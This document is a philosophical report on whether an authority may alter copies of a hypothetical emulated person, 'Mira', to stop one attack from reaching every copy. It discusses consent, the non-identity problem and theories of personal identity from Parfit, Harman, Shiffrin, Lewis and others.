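# Altering copies of emulated persons for security: consent, identity and mental integrity

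## Emulated persons, their copies and the reason to alter them

An emulated person is a human mind that runs as software and reproduces the workings of a particular brain. None exists yet. If one ever does, anyone with the file and enough hardware could run many copies of that person from it, and those copies would share the same weaknesses. An attack that works on one copy would probably work on all of them. A society that relied on emulated people might therefore alter its copies so that a single attack could not work on every one. *Mandated diversification* is a rule that requires such changes.

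Administrators can vary the software on a fleet of servers for the same reason with only the owner's permission, but diversifying copies of an emulated person means altering her mind, and she may object. Almost nobody has written directly about mandated diversification of emulated persons. The closest arguments come from a small literature on digital minds and their security. The rest come from bioethics, law and the philosophy of personal identity, which mostly deal with biological humans.

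### What a brain emulation is

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation gives those outputs because it carries out the same internal causal steps, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write in the diarist's style, but if it were asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, its answer would probably be invented. A true emulation would contain the memory itself, or could report that there was none.

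To build an emulation of a person, researchers would record the activity of the living brain. After death, they would preserve the tissue, cut it into very thin slices and image the slices to trace how the neurons connect. Modellers would then use both sets of data to set the parameters of the equations that represent neurons. Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that, besides the wiring diagram, an emulation needs hormones, other chemical signals and the rewiring that neural activity causes. Without this rewiring, a copy could not form lasting memories, and two copies of one person would hardly diverge.

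A human emulation is a long way off. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece imaged finely enough to show single synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole brain, and proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. They expect that recording every neuron in a living human brain will probably never be possible, so modellers would have to infer much of what the neurons do from their structure. A Chinese team has run a model with all 86 billion neurons on some 14,000 graphics processors, at least 65 times slower than real time, but Schons points out that the team extrapolated the model's wiring from a coarse MRI scan. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, put human emulation "likely a few decades away" and emulations of the fruit fly and the zebrafish at three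 to eight years. Its estimate is not independent, because one of its investigators co-wrote the 2025 report. Bradley and Saad (2025) are more guarded in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They write that detailed human emulations may not be feasible "for decades, if ever", but that AI could speed up the research.

Altering an emulated person can wrong her only if she has interests. The rest of this report assumes that emulated persons are conscious and have the same full moral status as any human adult. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively takes much the same view. It holds that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, and that two beings with the same functions and the same experience have the same moral status whatever they are made of. Some philosophers doubt that an emulation would be conscious. John Searle, for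 example, argued that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that two runs of one program contain twice as much experience as a single run, which implies that a million copies of one woman cannot count morally as one woman. They do not think equal status guarantees equal treatment, and would, for example, allow the law to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies.

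### Saved states and copies

A *saved state* is a stored record of an emulated person at one moment. It does not run, and nothing happens to her in it. Each time someone starts it, a *copy* wakes with all her memories up to the moment of saving, so starting it a thousand times produces a thousand copies who remember the same life.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out what an economy of such people might look like. A review of the book on the blog Slate Star Codex illustrates the use of a saved state with the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day. She sleeps one full night, and her employer saves her rested state. A copy starts work in the morning. When the copy tires, she finishes her current operation, the employer deletes her, and a fresh copy of the rested surgeon takes over, so no copy needs to sleep.

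Any such economy is likely to have many copies. An emulation would take vastly more computing to develop than to run, as Bradley and Saad note, so its makers would profit by selling its labour at scale. An employer with a thousand programming jobs to fill could look for one excellent programmer and run a thousand copies of her.

Copies differ from one another as soon as they have different experiences. The blog's review gives the example of several copies of one businessman in a bar. Some branched off in 2120 and others in 2105, so the 2105 copies lack fifteen years of memories that shaped the outlook of the 2120 copies. Emulations can also run faster or slower than a biological brain, which widens the gap. With enough hardware, one copy could live through a century in a week while another lived through seven days. An *alteration* is a deliberate change to the data that make up a copy's mind,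 as opposed to a change caused by her experience.

Experience alone might make copies diverge if they live long and separate lives. But the surgeon's employer restarts the same rested state every day, which is one of the practices that make copying profitable, so her copies never have time to become different people.

### Why one attack could reach every copy

The case for diversification rests on the risk that an attacker could experiment on exact copies to find psychological weaknesses and perfect an attack, then use it on the whole *clan*, meaning all the copies descended from one original person. Bostrom and Shulman include this risk in a list of ways in which changing a mind could become easier, "with or without the subject's consent".

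An attacker who steals a saved state of an emulated person can run it on private hardware and try to manipulate the copy with a threat, a forged message from a friend or a slow campaign of flattery. If the attempt fails, the attacker can delete the copy and start the saved state again. The new copy doesn't remember the attempt, so she has no reason to be on her guard. A swindler gets a few tries at most with a biological person, because the victim learns, but the holder of a saved state can make ten thousand, changing one detail at a time to see what makes the difference. Once an approach works, the attacker can use it on every other copy of her.

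Theft may not be necessary. Bostrom and Shulman observe that a population of agents with identical motives also supplies large datasets for predicting their behavior. In a comic example from the Slate Star Codex review, a copy of one celebrity looks up how often copies of another have agreed to a date (87.35% of the time) before asking. A fraudster could use the same kind of record.

Bostrom and Shulman write that breaches in a mostly digital world "could risk mass murder or alteration". They also see a stronger motive for attack than in ordinary war. Massacring a human population destroys what it produces, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces a digital population can leave the hardware intact and take over the production. Since one attack can spread easily to everyone who shares a vulnerability, a large part of the expected damage may come from rare events with very large consequences,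 such as the sudden loss of a whole clan.

Backups only partly solve the problem. The owner of a saved state can start it again after an attack, but the restarted copies have the same weakness and lack everything the lost copies experienced after they started running.

The argument applies best to copies that have only just started, and less well to copies that have lived apart for years and formed different habits and loyalties. Nobody knows how fast shared weaknesses fade, and finding out would require emulated people to study. The argument also covers only weaknesses in the mind itself. One attack may compromise many copies because they run on the same emulation software or in the same data centre, and Bostrom and Shulman mention dependence on shared infrastructure as another route for one-to-many attacks. Changing Mira's character would not fix a flaw in the machine that runs her, and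 an authority that could remove the danger by changing the machine would have no good reason to alter her mind.

Bostrom and Shulman do not themselves conclude that copies should differ. The safeguards they list against the misuse of mental modification include better cybersecurity, stricter standards of informed consent and restrictions on some kinds of modification. Better cybersecurity is neutral towards mandated diversification, but the other two would make it harder to carry out. They also describe alteration as one of the harms that victims of a breach would suffer, so an authority that alters copies to protect them needs to explain how its act differs from the attacker's.

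Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, connect the dangers of emulation to the balance of power between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if people can enforce property rights in computing time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. The emulated person is affected more directly, since whoever controls the processor decides whether she runs at all and can copy or edit her. Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that publishing emulation technology makes it safer if the computers are secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They lean tentatively towards the hopeful view.

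Their analysis complicates the case for diversification. If defenders have the advantage, an attack on a whole clan is unlikely and there is little reason to alter anyone. If attackers have the advantage, the reason is much stronger, but they could also target the authority's own equipment for rewriting minds. A thief who captured that equipment could use it to rewrite minds directly, without searching for psychological weaknesses. Whether alteration is justified therefore depends partly on how secure the process is.

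### The case of Mira

Mira is an emulated woman with 1,000,000 running copies, all started from one saved state. Each year there is a 1% chance of an attack that disables every unaltered copy. An authority proposes to divide the copies into ten groups of 100,000 and alter each group differently. Each group would then be a *variant*, a set of copies that have received the same alteration, and no unaltered copy would remain. The procedure would cause lasting impairment in 0.2% of the copies, or 2,000 people. These figures are invented, and no one can currently measure the real ones.

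The attack may never happen, but if it does, it will affect every copy. If each year's risk is independent of the others, the chance of at least one attack within ten years is a little under 10%. The impairments are almost certain and immediate, and would affect relatively few copies, who would otherwise have been well at least until an attack. How much the 2,000 impairments improve safety depends on whether an attacker who has beaten one variant can easily beat the other nine.

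Anyone who must approve the authority's plan, or judge it afterward, has to answer several questions in the right order, because the answer to one can change what a later one is about.

1. What would the alteration change in Mira's mind, and would the authority make the change in a copy that is already running or in the data before a copy starts?
2. Is the altered copy still Mira? If the change is deep enough to replace her with someone else, the authority cannot say that it is protecting her.
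3. Does the altered copy still belong to the clan, with whatever property, duties and standing come with membership?
4. Whose consent counts: that of the woman who agreed to the scan, of each copy, or of the clan as a body? And does agreement given before copying still hold for a copy who has since changed her mind?
5. What do mental integrity (the interest in being free from significant interference with one's mind without consent) and cognitive liberty (the freedom to decide about one's own mind) protect in her case?
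6. If some copies refuse, is the danger great enough to alter them anyway, and has the authority ruled out defences that leave their minds alone?
7. How will the authority test the alteration before it uses it on a million people, who will review the results, and what can anyone do for the 2,000 if the change cannot be undone?

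## What is altered, and whether the copy is already running

Suppose the attack on Mira's copies is a forged call from her brother, asking for a password. An engineer could sharpen her hearing so that she notices the forgery. The engineer could also delete the memory of a quarrel that makes her eager to please him, make her calmer under pressure, or make her care less about him. Any of these edits might stop the attack, but Mira would probably mind caring less about her brother much more than hearing better. Before anyone can judge a proposed alteration, the authority has to state whether it changes perception, memory, temperament or values.

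It also has to state how large the change is, and the number of altered connections is a poor measure of this. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose judging an emulation by how closely it matches the original person on a wide range of skills, as well as by the activity of its model neurons. The same tests could compare a copy before and after an edit. Linssen and Koene warn that effects too subtle to matter on their own can add up to large ones, and that missing connections could erase or distort memories. But a Mira who no longer loved her brother might pass every test of skill, so the authority would also have to ask her, and people who know her, what she cares about.

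The authority can choose each variant's change or draw it at random. A chosen change is easier to test but also easier to misuse. In a thought experiment by Bradley and Saad, a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values, which makes her safer for the company but doesn't benefit her. Random changes make it harder for the authority to pick traits that suit itself, and someone who steals the design learns less from it, but nobody can tell Mira in advance what she will be like. As a compromise, the authority could test a range of settings and draw only from those that seem harmless.

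If the authority keeps the file from before the edit, it can start the earlier Mira again, but the altered copy will still be altered. To repair her, engineers would have to reverse the edit in a mind that has gone on forming memories and habits around it.

### Four procedures

The same edit can wrong different people depending on how the authority carries it out. Bradley and Saad use *wrongful creation* for wronging someone by bringing her into existence, and *wrongful destruction* for wronging her by ending her existence. *Wrongful interference* means changing an existing person's mind in a way that wrongs her. They leave interference off their list of ten wrongs because they prefer to name particular kinds, such as brainwashing and deliberately stunting abilities, but they don't deny that it may be a wrong in itself.

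| Procedure | Wrong it mainly risks |
|---|---|
| Edit a saved state, then start a copy from it | Creation (or interference, if the saved state is a paused person) |
| Pause a running copy, edit her and resume her | Interference |
| Start an altered copy and delete the unaltered one | Destruction of the old copy, creation of the new one |
| Give copies different experiences without editing them | Interference, if the experiences are forced, deceptive or harmful |

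Editing a copy and replacing her can involve nearly the same steps. To edit a paused copy, the software might write her current state to a file, change the file and run it. To replace her, it might do the same and then erase the old file. An inspector would need to find out whether the new copy remembers everything up to the pause, because if she started from an older saved state, months of someone's life could be lost. The inspector would also need to find out whether the old copy kept running after the new one started, because then there were two women and the authority deleted one of them.

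In common-sense morality, destroying a person is a serious wrong unless there is a special excuse, such as self-defence. Bradley and Saad doubt that OpenMind has that excuse when it deletes copies of Emma. They compare the deletion to assassinating innocent scientists because someone might misuse their abilities. The excuse is even weaker for deleting Mira's unaltered copies, who are the attacker's targets. Keeping a deleted copy's file as a backup doesn't help much either. Bradley and Saad object that backups reduce wrongful destruction only by increasing wrongful creation, and they ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys the backups too.

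Giving copies different experiences can be gentle, such as letting them work in different cities and make different friends, or it can be brutal. OpenMind puts Emma through bereavement, betrayal and social exclusion to see whether her goals survive, and it repeatedly makes her afraid when she has unwanted thoughts until she stops having them. An authority that trained Mira's copies this way would interfere with them as seriously as if it had edited their files.

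### Whether an edited saved state has a victim

An authority that edits only saved states can argue that the edit wrongs no one. The altered copy did not exist before the edit, and without the edit the authority would have started somebody else or nobody. Her life is worth living, so the edit has not made her worse off.

This is a version of the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit set out in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983). A fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now and gives him a poor start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child, grown from different cells. Her decision is not worse for the child she has, as long as his life is worth living, because he would never have lived if she had waited. Parfit still believes that she should have waited, and rejects the principle that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for nobody.

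He tests this belief with two medical programmes that would each prevent 1,000 cases a year of the same disability. One treats women who are already pregnant, and the other advises women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving. If the state cancels the treatment, each disabled child can truthfully complain that it would have made him healthy. Children born disabled because the state cancelled the advice cannot make that complaint, since their parents would have had different children if they had waited. Parfit is inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile. In his view, when the same number of people will live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than others who might have lived in their place. He admits that he has no familiar principle to support this.

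Starting 100,000 altered copies of Mira instead of 100,000 unaltered ones is a choice of this kind, so for him the absence of a complaint would not excuse the authority. But the comparison also shows a weakness in the authority's defence. A child conceived two months later is a different individual because it comes from different cells, and no similar fact shows that an edited file produces a different individual. After a small edit, the woman who wakes may be the same woman who would have woken without it, and if the edit harms her, she is worse off. The defence works only if the edit is deep enough to replace her with someone else, and then the authority can no longer claim to be protecting her.

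Parfit describes another fourteen-year-old, who will soon become sterile and can have a child now or never. He sees no objection to her choice, as long as it is not worse for other people. Once a law forbids unaltered copies, an employer might compare itself to this girl, since it can lawfully start only an altered Mira or no Mira. The authority that wrote the law cannot make the same comparison, because it removed the option of starting an unaltered Mira.

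Some philosophers accept the authority's conclusion. David Boonin argues that creating a person whose life is worth living does not wrong her, even if she could not have existed without her hardships. He thinks we find this hard to believe because in ordinary life, when someone is badly off, an act has usually made her worse off. More philosophers side with Parfit and deny that an act must be bad for someone to be wrong. Others keep that requirement and try to show that an act can wrong or harm a person without making her worse off.

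James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can violate someone's rights even when it benefits her. In one of his examples, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Nonidentity Problem*, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life but still wronged him. By the same reasoning, an altered copy could complain that the authority violated her rights by damaging her mind for other people's purposes. The encyclopedia credits Parfit with an objection to such arguments: if someone doesn't regret an act that brought her into existence, we may treat her as having waived the right. That objection is less convincing for Mira than for a child, because an engineer who can edit her temperament may be able to remove her regrets.

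Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, complains that Woodward does not explain why people have some of these rights and lack others. She relies instead on harm, and holds that an act harms a person if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not have existed without it. The good things in the person's life do not excuse the harm when the agent could have provided similar benefits to someone else without similar harm. Harman imagines a man whose years in a Nazi concentration camp deepened his understanding so much that his life went better overall. The Nazis harmed him and acted wrongly even though he does not wish those years had never happened.

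On this account, a copy who wakes impaired has a strong complaint if the authority could have started a healthy one, and the pleasures of her life do not excuse the impairment. But an unaltered copy would be exposed to the attack, which is also a harm, and Harman holds that averting a worse harm justifies causing harm much more easily than accompanying benefits do. Harman also measures harm against a healthy state, so a variant who is merely more suspicious of phone calls may not be harmed at all. The account therefore supports complaints from the 2,000 impaired copies in the example much better than complaints from the other 998,000, who would need something like Woodward's rights to object to the change itself.

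Seana Shiffrin draws a sharper line between preventing harm and conferring a benefit. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* illustrate it with the example of burning someone's arm without his consent, which is permissible if it saves his face from burning, but much less clearly so if it makes his face staggeringly attractive. Shiffrin counts being brought into existence as a benefit, not the prevention of harm, because a person who is never conceived suffers no harm. Whether a protective edit counts as a rescue depends on what the authority would otherwise have done. If it was going to start a copy of Mira anyway, the edit may save that copy from something worse. But if it starts her only because the edit has made her safe enough to use, starting her subjects her to both the danger and the impairment.

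On accounts like Harman's and Shiffrin's, it is hard to say which conditions count as harms. Shiffrin accepts a further drawback of her account, that nearly all parents become liable for burdens they impose on their children by having them. Woollard's *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* concludes that such accounts solve the problem only in part, but agrees that we can harm future people and that this gives us a reason to stop. Even a partial solution defeats the claim that editing a saved state can never wrong the person who wakes from it.

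### Why a good life does not cancel the wrong

Bradley and Saad list features of Emma's creation that most human births lack, but they do not offer a general theory of when creating someone is wrong. OpenMind makes her for its own purposes and does not plan to love her or promote her happiness for her sake. It can foresee the harms it will inflict on her and knows they are mainly for the benefit of others. Because it is a company, it also cannot appeal to the place that raising children has in a good human life. Several of these features would be present if an authority created variants of Mira to make a clan more secure, although a mild edit would do far less harm than Emma's millions of years of testing.

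OpenMind might answer that Emma's life is good on balance and that she would realistically not have been created otherwise. It could also give her extra pleasure to make up for her treatment. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, and compare them to shoppers, most of whom choose cheaper meat over meat from animals that lived well. They also deny that compensation removes the wrong, using an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: he could not justify punching a colleague in the nose by pointing out that he once helped her get a large pay rise.

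Their remaining point, which applies directly to Mira, is that a benefit to one person does not repair a wrong to another, whatever one thinks about balancing good and bad within one life. Stealing from someone is no less wrong because the thief gives a stranger a generous present. The authority therefore cannot tell the 2,000 impaired copies that the safety of the other 998,000 has compensated them. It might still argue that the danger was great enough to justify harming them, but it would have to defend that claim openly and would still owe them help.

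### When a saved state is a paused person

Applying the non-identity problem to copies assumes that starting one is something like having a child, but it may be more like waking a patient. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay about software copies of people, describes a copy's first activation as a birth, which nobody can agree to beforehand, but also likens the process to bringing a patient out of a medically induced coma.

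Suppose Mira's employer pauses her on Monday night and stores her in a single file, with no other copy running. She expects to wake on Tuesday and has promised to ring her brother. If an engineer edits the file overnight, Mira has a complaint that no unconceived child could have, because she already had a life when she was changed. Shiffrin's argument about creation would not apply to her either. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, Shiffrin would presumably give up that argument for people who existed before conception and had an interest in being conceived. Mira's interest in waking is of that kind.

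Mira's position resembles that of an unconscious patient in another of Parfit's examples. A surgeon saves the patient from blindness but leaves a scar on his face, and deserves no blame for operating without consent because the patient could not be asked. But the authority can usually start the file, ask Mira and pause her again, so it has the surgeon's excuse only if waking her would be dangerous.

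Editing a duplicate of a spare file, by contrast, interrupts nobody's plans. If a copy of Mira woke on Tuesday as planned and rang her brother, her life has continued, and the file from Monday night looks more like a record of her than a woman waiting to wake. The surgeon whose employer starts the same rested state every morning is usually in this situation. Someone might object that Monday's Mira could equally have expected to wake from the spare. Whether she would wake in both copies, in one or in neither depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

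In an intermediate case, the running Mira has lived for twenty years since the save, and the old file may be the only remaining record of commitments she has since abandoned. A file can also change from a spare into a last record without anyone touching it. If an attack permanently disables every running copy of Mira, a saved state that was one record among many becomes all that is left of her. An authority would be most tempted to alter it then, to prevent another attack, but that is also when she would have the strongest claim to wake as she was. Keeping an untouched original alongside the edited duplicate protects her only if someone is allowed to run the original. Otherwise, she would stay paused for good.

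### The choice of procedure for Mira

Mira's million copies are already running, so an authority that pauses and edits them cannot use the non-identity argument. Each of the 2,000 copies who come out impaired would have been well without the edit.

Her own prospects matter as well as the clan's. If one attack can reach only one of the ten variants, each copy's yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.1%. Within about three months, that reduction makes up for a 0.2% chance of impairment, provided that the attack would be at least as bad for her as the impairment. But attackers might develop a separate attack for each variant, each with a 1% chance of success a year, which would leave every copy in as much danger as before. The clan would still be far less likely to lose everyone at once, but the copy would have risked impairment without becoming any safer herself, so the authority could not defend the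 edit as a rescue.

If the authority instead edits ten saved states and starts 100,000 copies from each, the copies already running stay unaltered and remain vulnerable for as long as they run. Suppose each edit has a 0.2% chance of going wrong, and a faulty edit impairs every copy who starts from that file. There is about a 98% chance that nobody is impaired and a 2% chance that at least 100,000 people are. The expected number impaired is still 2,000, but one mistake can now affect a whole variant, and diversification is supposed to prevent that sort of shared failure.

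Replacing the running copies would be the hardest procedure to defend. The authority would delete a million people for certain in order to avoid a 1% yearly chance that an attacker disables the same million. If it started the altered copies from the original saved state, they would also lack what the deleted copies had learned and would not know the people those copies had met.

Letting the copies diverge through ordinary life would avoid both the deletions and the 2,000 impairments, but it would take time. If the copies took five years to stop sharing the weakness, the chance of a successful attack in the meantime would be just under 5%.

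## Whether the altered copy is the same person

If the authority edits Mira's saved state and starts a copy from it, the woman who wakes may or may not be the Mira whose mind the file records. If engineers pause a copy who has been running for years, make the same edit and resume her, the same question arises about whether she is still the same person. The answers can differ because one saved state can have a million successors, while a running copy normally has only one.

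"The same person" also has two senses, which Parfit (1984) illustrates with a billiard ball in *Reasons and Persons*. If someone paints a white ball red, it is no longer exactly like it was before (*qualitative identity*), but it is still the same ball (*numerical identity*). A friend who complains that Mira hasn't been the same person since the edit usually means that her character has changed, whereas the philosophical question is whether Mira still exists.

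Most of the theories below grew out of thought experiments about brain transplants and replicas, and a few address uploaded minds.

### Why copying already strains identity

Perfect copies raise a problem of identity even before anyone edits them. If copies A and B are both numerically identical to the Mira in the file, then A and B are the same person. But A can be asleep while B is talking on the phone, and if someone hurts A, B feels nothing, so they are two people. They therefore cannot both be identical to the Mira in the file, and since they started out exactly alike, neither has the better claim.

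In Parfit's biological version, surgeons divide his brain and put one half into the body of each of his two brothers. Both men wake up remembering his life. He would have survived if only one half had been transplanted, so it seems wrong to say that a second success kills him. Nothing could make him one of the men rather than the other. It is also hard to say that he is both, since they might live at opposite ends of the Earth, meet years later and play tennis without recognising each other. Parfit concludes that he is best described as neither, but that this hardly matters, because his relation to each man contains everything that ordinary survival contains. He compares fearing division as a kind of death to regarding a drug that doubles your remaining years as fatal.

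Mira's variants cannot all be numerically identical to the woman in the saved state, but neither could a million unaltered copies. A critic of the authority therefore needs a stronger objection than the variants' lack of identity with her.

### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit builds his account from direct psychological links. A person has such a link to her earlier self when she remembers an experience she had then, carries out an intention she formed then, or still has the same belief, desire or trait of character. *Psychological connectedness* means that such links hold. It comes in degrees, since Mira today might have several thousand links to Mira yesterday, or only one. He calls connectedness *strong* if the number of links over any day is at least half the number that hold, every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people.

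Strong connectedness weakens over time, so it cannot be what makes someone the same person. Parfit was strongly connected to himself from one day to the next, but he had few direct links with himself twenty years earlier, even though he was still the same person. So he defines *psychological continuity* as an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Parfit (1973) had already defined continuity as having no degrees, much as two people are either related or not. It can therefore be used to tell whether a chain has broken, but not to measure how much of Mira an alteration has removed.

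On the psychological criterion, as Parfit states it, a later person is Mira if she is psychologically continuous with Mira, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is also continuous with Mira. A running copy who wakes from a light edit meets this criterion if no one has started a duplicate of her. A copy started from an edited saved state fails it if other copies are running, and only for that reason. Parfit holds that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he calls *Relation R*, and that it makes little difference whether they hold with one later person or several.

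The age of the saved state makes a larger difference. Parfit describes a sleeping pill that erases the last half-hour before sleep. Someone who has taken it is on a short branch of his own life, and must leave himself a letter if he wants to know later what he decided. The surgeon whose employer deletes her each evening and starts her rested state the next morning is in much the same position, except that she loses a day. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, observes that people who care about psychological similarity might think such a deletion no worse than forgetting a night of carousing. But Parfit agrees that a long overlap is different, and that if a replica split off forty years ago and has led his own life since, his surviving you is better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival.

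A security plan might delete running copies and start altered ones from an old file. Shulman distinguishes an emulation's *copy-descendants*, who are copied from her, from her *copy-siblings*, who share an ancestor with her. If a woman has run for ten years since the file was saved, her replacement would be only a copy-sibling. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by splitting in two, and points out that two of them on separate branches are each continuous with their common ancestor but not with each other. So even on his generous account, the deleted woman does not survive in her replacement, though the woman she was ten years ago might.

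### Counting what an alteration removes

Suppose that engineers alter a running copy of Mira once a day for ten days, and that each alteration keeps 90% of the copy's remaining links with the original Mira. Ignoring ordinary forgetting, the copy has fewer than half of the original links after the seventh alteration and about 35% (0.9^10) after the tenth. She is then no longer strongly connected to the original Mira, but she is still continuous with her, because each day she was strongly connected to the copy of the day before.

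This result depends on assuming that the edits are independent. She could still have 90% of her links if all ten edits adjusted the same small group of traits, such as her trust in callers, but she would have none if each edit removed a different tenth of the original links.

An authority could exploit the gap between continuity and connectedness. Removing 65% of Mira's links in one night would break the chain, whereas removing them in ten instalments would not, though both methods might produce exactly the same woman. Parfit's account blocks this, because he denies that continuity is all that matters. He imagines knowing that in two days the only experiences he will remember are those he has tomorrow. The chain of memory would be intact, but he thinks most people would still deeply regret the loss. A limit on alteration should therefore apply to the total loss from a fixed starting point.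 Mira also loses links with her past in ordinary life, but this happens over decades, and she has time to replace what she loses with experiences of her own.

If two variants each keep 80% of their links with the original Mira, and the losses are independent, they share 64% of the original links. The figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how much the losses overlap. With independent losses, about 11% of the original links would survive in all ten variants. If each variant kept only 70%, any two would share 49%, so both would be strongly connected to Mira but share less than half of the original links. These figures measure resemblance. A memory that two variants share links each of them to the original Mira, who had the experience, but does not make either variant a later stage of the other.

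How much a change matters depends on which traits it affects, so a percentage can't measure it. Parfit calls it too crude to say that keeping nine-tenths of the psychological connections is nine-tenths as good as survival. He imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all memories of a wretched life, and he regards the result as an improvement. In another example, he imagines that only socialism and Wagner's music give his life meaning. Merging with a conservative who hates Wagner might then be nearly as bad as death, although many of his other traits would survive.

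### The combined spectrum

Parfit's *combined spectrum* is an argument that some changes could leave Mira in existence and others end her without there being a line between them. Parfit imagines a range of operations that scientists might perform on him. At the near end, they do nothing. In the next case, they replace a few of his cells, and he wakes with a few apparent memories of Greta Garbo's life and a liking for acting. Further along, they replace more cells, and the resulting person is less like him and more like Garbo. At the far end, they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo at thirty out of new matter.

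Parfit would clearly survive at the near end of the range and clearly not at the far end. Anyone who thinks that the question of whether he survives always has a yes-or-no answer must believe that, somewhere in the range, a few cells make the difference between life and death. No experiment could find that point. Somewhere along the range the person who wakes would begin to deny being Parfit, but Parfit sees no reason to trust that belief. He finds it more plausible that the question has no answer in the middle cases. Someone who knew exactly which cells and memories remained would have nothing further to discover.

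Many people find this hard to accept, and Parfit admits the difficulty. If the person who wakes will be in agony, I want to know whether I will feel it, and "partly" seems to make no sense as an answer. Some philosophers also distrust arguments from imagined cases. W. V. Quine doubted that our words have fixed meanings in situations nobody has had to describe. Parfit answers that such cases reveal what we already believe about ourselves, and that these beliefs may be false.

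The spectrum is closer to practice for emulated people, because an engineer could try to blend two files in any proportion. Nobody knows whether the files in the middle would run as coherent minds. If most did not, the series would have gaps, and a gap might provide the natural boundary that Parfit thinks is missing. If they did, a law that counted a variant with 60% of Mira's original links as Mira, and one with 59% as a stranger, would draw an arbitrary line. Parfit does not object to drawing one, as long as nobody treats the first variant as Mira's survival and the second as her death. Asking the altered copy who she is would not settle whether she is Mira, and experiments on how other people judge changed minds can only show where those people would draw the line.

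### Whether an engineer is the right kind of cause

Parfit sets out three versions of the psychological criterion, which differ in what they count as the right kind of cause. The narrow version requires the normal cause, the wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause. The narrow version allows a person's character to change radically if she changes it deliberately, grows older or responds to experience. It does not allow radical and unwanted changes that come from "direct tampering with the brain".

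Taken literally, the narrow version implies that no one survives emulation, because the normal cause of memory includes the survival of the brain. One could adapt it by treating the ordinary running of the emulation as normal for an emulated person. An imposed edit that transformed Mira's character would then break the continuity, while a mild edit might not. An edit she had asked for is harder to classify, because it is both tampering and a change she chose. If wanting the change is enough to make it normal, two copies could receive identical edits and only the willing one would remain Mira.

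Parfit accepts any cause. He compares unusual causes to artificial eyes that give a blind person accurate visual experiences, which are just as good as seeing even if we decline to call them that. An unreliable treatment that cures someone has cured him as thoroughly as a reliable one would have. It is sensible to prefer reliable methods in advance, but if Mira's procedure impairs 0.2% of copies, the unharmed copies have not survived any less because others were impaired.

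This debate is about links between an earlier and a later person, and a newly inserted trait is not such a link. If Mira was trusting and an engineer makes her suspicious, her suspicion connects her to nothing in her past, whatever caused it. Accepting links with any cause therefore helps the authority only with what it preserves, such as memories that an engineer copies from one file to another. A trait that Mira had decided to acquire comes closest to an exception, because it at least fulfils an earlier intention.

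Whether an inserted memory is a real memory depends partly on its source. Parfit describes a climber who is knocked unconscious and later hears from a companion what the companion shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember the shout. The apparent memory is accurate, but it comes from the companion's report, so it is not a real memory. An engineer who wrote a childhood scene into Mira's file from her brother's diary would create the same kind of apparent memory. If the engineer instead restored a deleted scene from Mira's own backup, the memory would still derive from her experience. The route would be abnormal, but the wide version accepts an abnormal route if it is reliable.

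An insertion may remove nothing, so a count of surviving psychological links may not detect it, but it can still matter. For Parfit, the value to someone of her relation to a later person depends partly on whether she would find that person's features good or repugnant. Mira therefore needs to know what the authority's edit added as well as what it preserved.

### Views on which every copy can be Mira

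Parfit gives up the idea that identity is what matters. David Lewis tried to keep it by treating a person as a series of stages spread out over time. Two people can share their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, each altered copy continues a person who was already present in the saved state, together with everyone else who shares that past. A running copy remains the same person after a mild edit. Lewis also allowed stages to belong to the same person to different degrees, so a Mira who kept 35% of her links would belong with the original only weakly.

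The drawback is that the number of people present when Mira was scanned depends on how many copies anyone later starts from the file. If an employer starts one more copy thirty years later, one more person was at the scan than would otherwise have been. Parfit calls the proposal elegant and ingenious but denies that it solves the problem. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, a paper on identity and legal responsibility, also rejects it and instead distinguishes types from tokens.

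Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, explains that distinction with books. Every printed *Hamlet* is a separate *token*, or physical instance, of one *type*, the play. He argues that a person's body determines which token she is, and her psychology determines which type. If a scanner destroys someone and produces a thousand replicas, the original token is gone and the type has a thousand new tokens. Each copy started from Mira's file is therefore a new token, and it is still of the Mira type if the edit is small enough. A running copy edited in place is the same token, and usually the same type.

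A copy of *Hamlet* is still *Hamlet* if it has a misprint, but probably not if it has a new last act. Comparing a person to a book does not show how much alteration between these extremes would make a copy a different person. Bernard Williams had considered a similar idea, and observed that copies of a person would diverge with experience and come to look like manuscripts that someone has written over.

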